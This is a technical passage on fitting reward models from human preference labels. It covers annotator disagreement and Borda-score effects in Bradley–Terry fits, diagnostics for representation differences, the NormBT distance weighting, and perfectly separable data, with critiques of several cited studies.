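The same rates of 60%, 60% and 88% can come from annotators who make no mistakes but want different things. Suppose 48% of them rank the responses A–B–C, 12% rank them A–C–B, and 40% rank them B–C–A. Although 60% put A first, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B first. That ranking was an error under limited attention, but here it is a compromise, since only 12% put B last and 40% put A last. Asking people twice can help separate the two explanations, because people with fixed values repeat their answers, while inattentive ones often change them.

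Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this problem to RLHF in 2024 as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who gave them. They also restated an older result about pooled votes, which Halpern and colleagues trace back to Zermelo. If every response has its own free reward and the compared responses are drawn independently from one distribution, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance of being preferred to a random draw. The fit does this because it matches each response's average win rate. In the example, B wins 64% of its comparisons with the other two and A wins 60%.

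A pooled reward thus measures how widely people accept a response, and it depends on which other responses are being compared. Adding a paraphrase of B that ties with B lowers B's average to 59% and puts A back on top, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-copies all the time. The ranking also depends on how the dataset stores votes. If it replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, responses are ranked by how many pairwise majorities they win, which also puts A first.

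One remedy is to record who gave each label and fit separate weights for each person or group, which requires many labels from each. Thies and colleagues describe another, which is to train several reward functions so that the share of them scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This preserves the disagreement but multiplies the compute needed for training, and someone still has to decide how to weight the rewards when training the policy.

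### If only the order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. They tested a simpler method than Bradley–Terry training: they marked each response as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier on single responses, and used its log-odds as the reward.

The experiments compared the method with Bradley–Terry training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using responses from six language models. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with a logistic link adding noise to their labels. Each trained reward model then selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the improvement was measured using the simulated annotator's own reward.

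The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry training. With 40,000 labels, Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as that share rose towards 38%. At a fixed, fairly high noise level, the classifiers did better for every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so these results don't test whether it describes human labels. They show that a correct model of the labels doesn't guarantee the best ranking from a limited dataset. A developer who needs only the order of outputs will therefore find it more useful to compare both methods on best-of-N selection than to check calibration.

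The classifier estimates how often a response beats whatever it was paired with, which for random pairs is again the Borda score. When pairs are not random, a response can score higher because its opponents were weak. For example, a response with a reward of 1 wins 73% of its comparisons against opponents at 0, while a response with a reward of 2 wins only 50% against opponents at 2, so the classifier would rank the weaker response higher. Bradley–Terry training accounts for the strength of the opponents, so it is the safer choice when strong and weak responses face different competition.

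## Testing the model of the feature differences

Because Δ doesn't depend on the labels, a developer can check its distribution before paying for labels. Generating more pairs takes only compute, so samples of ten thousand or more are realistic.

### A procedure

1. Run each prompt with each of its two responses through the model, and save the hidden state that the reward layer will read.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as y₁, so that the annotators' choices don't affect the differences, then subtract to get Δ.
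3. Tag each pair with its prompt type, such as code, mathematics or open-ended chat, and with the models that wrote the responses.
4. Split the prompts into two halves. Use one half to find the leading eigenvectors of Σ_Δ and, if labels exist, to fit w. Use the other half for all measurements.
5. Measure the variance and excess kurtosis of Δ along those directions, along random directions and along single features. Also record the correlations between features, the spread of the squared length ‖Δ‖², and the share of pairs whose length is less than a tenth of the median.
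6. Repeat step 5 within each prompt type.

The coin toss leaves Σ_Δ unchanged, because Δ and −Δ give the same ΔΔᵀ. But it makes the distribution symmetric, so a symmetric histogram is not evidence that the distribution is Gaussian.

Splitting the prompts matters because sampling noise distorts eigenvalues. Suppose that 4,096 uncorrelated Gaussian features all have variance 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. With 10,000 pairs, the sample eigenvalues will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. If a direction has almost no variance in one half of the data, its variance in the other half shows whether that was due to sampling noise.

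A developer who can sample fresh responses from the same model can also test whether the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt. If they are, the variance of Δ in any direction is twice the within-prompt variance of single responses in that direction. The variance will be much smaller than this for edited pairs, and may be larger along the reward direction for best-versus-worst pairs.

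### How many directions matter

A common measure of effective dimension is

$$d_\Sigma = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ_Δ. It equals d if all the eigenvalues are equal and is close to 1 if one of them dominates.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) report figures that put an upper bound on d_Σ. They used a language model to name the considerations that matter in a domain, such as conciseness or emotional resonance, and found a direction for each in the 4,096-dimensional space of the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For language-model responses, fifteen of these directions captured 6.2% of the variance of Δ, which was 14.4% of the most that any fifteen directions could capture. The top fifteen principal components therefore held about 43% of the variance, so d_Σ for this collection of responses can't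 exceed about 80.

That estimate comes from pairs drawn across the whole collection, so it includes differences in topic, which would cancel between two responses to one prompt. A small collection also makes the variance look more concentrated than it is. For the 100 films, the same calculation puts 31% of the variance in the leading ten components, but even evenly spread features would have given about 13%.

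A direction with high variance isn't necessarily relevant to preferences. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the ten named directions captured about half as much variance as the leading ten principal components, but rewards fitted on the named directions predicted people's choices better for dilemmas and about as well for films.

### Why a bell-shaped projection proves little

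If Δ is Gaussian, its projection onto every direction is Gaussian too. But a few projections can be Gaussian even when Δ is not. Let z be a standard Gaussian variable, and let Δ be (z, z) or (z, −z) with equal probability. Each coordinate is exactly Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but their sum is zero half of the time, so Δ is not Gaussian.

Random directions are especially uninformative in high dimensions. A random direction mixes thousands of features in small amounts, so the central limit theorem can make the projection look Gaussian even when the features are not. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any particular direction is typically only 1/64, so it will almost never point along a direction that matters.

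Three artificial datasets with 4,096 uncorrelated features show what each measurement can detect. In the second, the features are yes/no, and each is present in 5% of responses. In the third, the features are Gaussian for each prompt, but their standard deviation is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half.

| Measurement | Gaussian | Rare yes/no features | Gaussian, two kinds of prompt |
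|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis along a random direction | 0 | 0.006 | 1.9 |
| Excess kurtosis of a single feature | 0 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Pairs in which a given feature doesn't differ | 0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of ‖Δ‖², relative to its mean | 2.2% | 4.8% | 80% |

With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.05 for Gaussian data, so we can't distinguish the yes/no features from Gaussian ones by the kurtosis along the random direction. We can still detect the mixture of prompts this way, because a prompt with a larger standard deviation spreads the differences more widely in every direction. Separating the results by prompt type would make the last column match the first.

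The squared length of Δ is useful because it doesn't depend on a choice of direction. If Δ is Gaussian with mean zero, its squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d_Σ), which is about 16% when d_Σ is 80. A much larger observed relative standard deviation suggests a mixture.

The fitted w is the most useful direction to check for most purposes, because the margins determine how many pairs are near-ties and how many are easy. If the margins are close to Gaussian on each type of prompt, a developer could use that to predict the share of near-ties, even if Δ as a whole is clearly not Gaussian.

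### Counting the features that differ

The binomial model requires yes/no features. These can come from a classifier, or from a sparse autoencoder if a feature counts as present when its activation is above zero. Let qⱼ be the share of pairs in which feature j differs. If the features differ independently, the number that differ has mean Σqⱼ and variance Σqⱼ(1 − qⱼ). A binomial that uses the average qⱼ for every feature would slightly overstate this variance.

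If 200 features each differ independently in 9.5% of pairs, the number of differences per pair should have a mean of 19 and a variance of about 17. If the observed variance is 60 but falls close to the predicted value within each prompt type, mixing prompt types caused the excess. If it stays high within each type, the features probably come in groups, as headings and bullet points do. Another check compares qⱼ, the share of pairs in which feature j differs, with 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the share of all responses that have the feature. A lower qⱼ suggests that the prompt largely determines whether the feature appears.

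Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence on correlation between features, though their features are continuous. After making their directions orthogonal, they measured how much of each projection's variance the other projections couldn't predict. The average was 90% for wines but only 54% for language-model responses, where the dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. If yes/no versions of such qualities are as correlated, a binomial model that assumes independence will understate the variance of the count.

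SparseRM and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* look for sparse features whose activity correlates with people's preferences. A feature can correlate with preferences whether or not it appears independently of the other features, so these results don't show whether the binomial model holds.

### What principal components and embeddings reveal

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether the directions in which responses' features differ most also predict which response is preferred. The study computed chosen-minus-rejected feature differences for 550,000 pairs, subtracted the mean, and used each leading eigenvector as a reward. On RewardBench, the first component did about as well as a reward layer trained on the labels: 73.5% against 73.3% with features from a trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma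 reward model, and 86.9% against 86.2% with features from a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model.

Their theoretical explanation doesn't hold. They argue that, for small margins, the best weights under a squared penalty form an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. But the constant in their approximation is −1/4, so a nonzero solution would need a negative eigenvalue. Covariance matrices have none, so the only solution is w = 0. Subtracting the mean also removes the average chosen-minus-rejected difference, which a linear model could have used to learn the direction of the preferences. A more likely explanation for the result is that training a reward model spreads its features out along the reward direction, so that direction ends up with the most variance.

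Other components did well on particular qualities. The best one for humor scored 96.4% on the smaller model, compared with 69.0% for the trained layer. The researchers picked the best of 100 components on the test data itself, but with at least 80 examples per quality, the best of 100 useless components would reach only about 65% by chance.

They also combined the 100 components, using 15 examples from each RewardBench category to set the weights. This raised the Gemma reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to 81.4%, but combining 100 random directions the same way reached 78.7%, so much of the gain came from adapting to the test categories. The method also worked on gemma-2-9b-it, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, where it scored 83.0%, compared with 75.9% for a trained layer. The weights were concentrated on the first few components for chat prompts and mostly on the first fifty for reasoning,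 but were spread fairly evenly over all hundred for safety, which is another reason to separate results by prompt type.

Im and Li examined the geometry of the vectors for single statements in two papers. Their 2024 paper found evidence of a shared component and nearly orthogonal concepts in Llama-2-7B. They later found that the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have nearly constant lengths and form tight clusters. If two vectors in a cluster deviate from its mean in unrelated directions, these measurements imply a distance of about 58 between them, far less than the 279 that the lengths alone would allow.

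The later paper's von Mises–Fisher model also makes a sharper prediction, which the paper doesn't test: with 4,096 dimensions and an average cosine similarity of 0.956 to the cluster mean, each statement's similarity should be within about 0.001 of that average. The variance Im and Li report is between persona averages, so it doesn't show how much individual statements vary. The model also assumes that statements spread evenly in every direction around the mean. The concentrated variance that Wojtowicz and colleagues found makes this doubtful, though they used a different encoder.

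None of these studies directly tests whether the differences between two responses to a prompt are Gaussian, or whether the number of yes/no features that differ is binomial.

### Connectivity in real datasets

When Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity on four real datasets, SHP had the highest connectivity to the UltraFeedback test pairs, but training on UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet training on it gave slightly higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and about 21% of random orderings would match the accuracy ranking at least as well as connectivity did. Each figure comes from five random seeds, which reduce the noise in training but don't make up for the small number of datasets.

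UltraFeedback's connectivity to itself came out at 0.0009 instead of 1. Ordinary sampling noise doesn't explain a value this low, because with Gaussian differences and 10,000 pairs on each side, the estimate would still be about 0.11. Very heavy tails could account for the gap, since a few unusual test pairs may differ in directions that the training pairs hardly cover. A useful control is to split one dataset in half, measure the connectivity between the halves, and divide the other datasets' values by the result.

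Estimating connectivity for nonlinear rewards requires searching for the two reward functions that agree most on the training pairs relative to how much they disagree on the test responses. Any two functions give an upper bound on connectivity, so an incomplete search overestimates it. On Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic items, repeated searches usually agreed to within 3% when connectivity was high, but varied by 96% in the setting with the easiest negatives, where connectivity was very low.

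### Close pairs get weak updates

The lengths of the differences also affect training. A gradient step on a pair moves the weights w by a distance proportional to ‖Δ‖ times the prediction error, which is the probability that the current weights assign to the opposite label. If two pairs have the same prediction error but their differences have lengths 1 and 10, the second pair moves the weights ten times as far.

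Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that giving larger updates to pairs whose representations are farther apart misdirects training, because a correct solution and one with a single fatal error can have nearly the same representation. Among pairs with similar prediction errors, they found that the gradient for the whole network still grew with this distance. On RewardBench, pairs in the reasoning category were the closest together and got the weakest updates.

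Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖Δ‖, where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with and without this weight.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Reported change in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | +1.7 points |
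| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | +1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | +1.2 points |

Scores fell in some other categories, by 2.2 points in chat and 1.1 in safety for the Llama model trained on Skywork data. With gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback, capping the size of gradients alone gave about half of the reasoning gain. Without the running average, the overall score fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% reached with the ordinary loss. Reward models trained with NormBT also picked better responses from up to 402 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model.

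Calling the dependence on distance a bias is debatable. If the features are frozen and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a longer difference carries more information about w. NormBT's weight μ/‖Δ‖ doesn't depend on the label, so the fit still converges to the true w, but it uses the data less efficiently. For example, if margins are near zero and half the differences have length 1 and half have length 3, NormBT needs 25% more comparisons for the same precision.

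The gains therefore probably have another cause. If no reward fits all the preferences, NormBT fits close pairs better and distant ones worse, which would explain why reasoning improved while some other categories declined. When a network is trained for a limited number of steps, NormBT may also help close pairs affect it before training ends.

A developer considering NormBT should first check whether many of the closest pairs are duplicates or trivial rewordings. Under NormBT, two near-identical drafts with an arbitrary label move w about as far as any other pair with the same prediction error, whereas without it they would barely move w. If there are many such pairs, it makes sense to remove them before training.

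### Perfectly separable data

A set of labels is separable if some weight vector w gives the chosen response the higher reward in every pair. Maximum likelihood without a penalty then has no finite solution. The signs of this are 100% training accuracy, a loss that keeps falling towards zero, and weights that keep growing. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so a training curve can look as if it has converged.

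The pairs can be separable even when the labels are meaningless. If Δ has a continuous distribution and coin flips decide the labels, the probability that n pairs with d features are separable equals the probability that n − 1 fair coins show fewer than d heads, by a classical counting result. With 4,096 features, this probability is 100% for up to 4,096 pairs, 98% for 8,000, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400.

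Labels that follow a real reward stay separable at larger numbers of pairs. With Gaussian differences, a logistic link and margins with a standard deviation of 2, the limit in large-sample theory is about 2.9 pairs per feature, or roughly 12,000 pairs for 4,096 features. Pukdee and colleagues' four training sets have 10,000 pairs each, which is below this limit. Their average fitted margins of 8.8 to 11.3 correspond to preference probabilities above 99.98%, which seem too high for human choices. The margins may reflect when training stopped as much as how strong the preferences were.

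Separation can also affect a single weight. Suppose a yes/no feature has a true weight of 1 and differs in only five pairs, which are otherwise evenly matched. There is a 21% chance that the outputs with the feature win all five comparisons or lose all five. If that happens, the fitted weight is infinite, no matter how many other pairs the dataset contains. With a hundred such features, about twenty would have infinite fitted weights.

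A linear program can detect both cases. It restricts each weight to between −1 and 1, requires every chosen response to have at least as high a reward as the rejected one, and maximizes the sum of the reward differences. If the maximum is above zero, at least one combination of weights has no finite estimate.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a squared penalty on w, which always gives a finite solution. The resulting ranking may be good, but the penalty largely determines the size of the margins. A developer who needs probabilities should use held-out labels to choose the penalty or rescale the margins.

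Reducing the number of features makes separation less likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues had only 20 choices from each person, so a reward on all 4,096 features could have fitted any set of answers. They therefore kept only ten directions. Random answers would still be separable half the time, so they also used a squared penalty. The choice of directions mattered, since the named ones predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

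A reward model that drops features has to give the same reward to responses that differ only in those features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studied this by converting embeddings into binary codes and giving every response with the same code the same reward. The loss from treating different responses as the same fell as the codes grew longer, but on synthetic data, finer representations also revealed more preference cycles, which no single reward can fit.

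Collecting more varied pairs addresses the cause of the separation. If the response with code has won every time, the useful new pairs are those in which one response has code and the other has a different strength, such as a clearer explanation, so that either might win. Labeling existing pairs a second time can also help if annotators sometimes disagree. Adding more pairs in which a strong model beats a weak one on everything won't help, because the weights that separated the old data will probably separate the new data as well.
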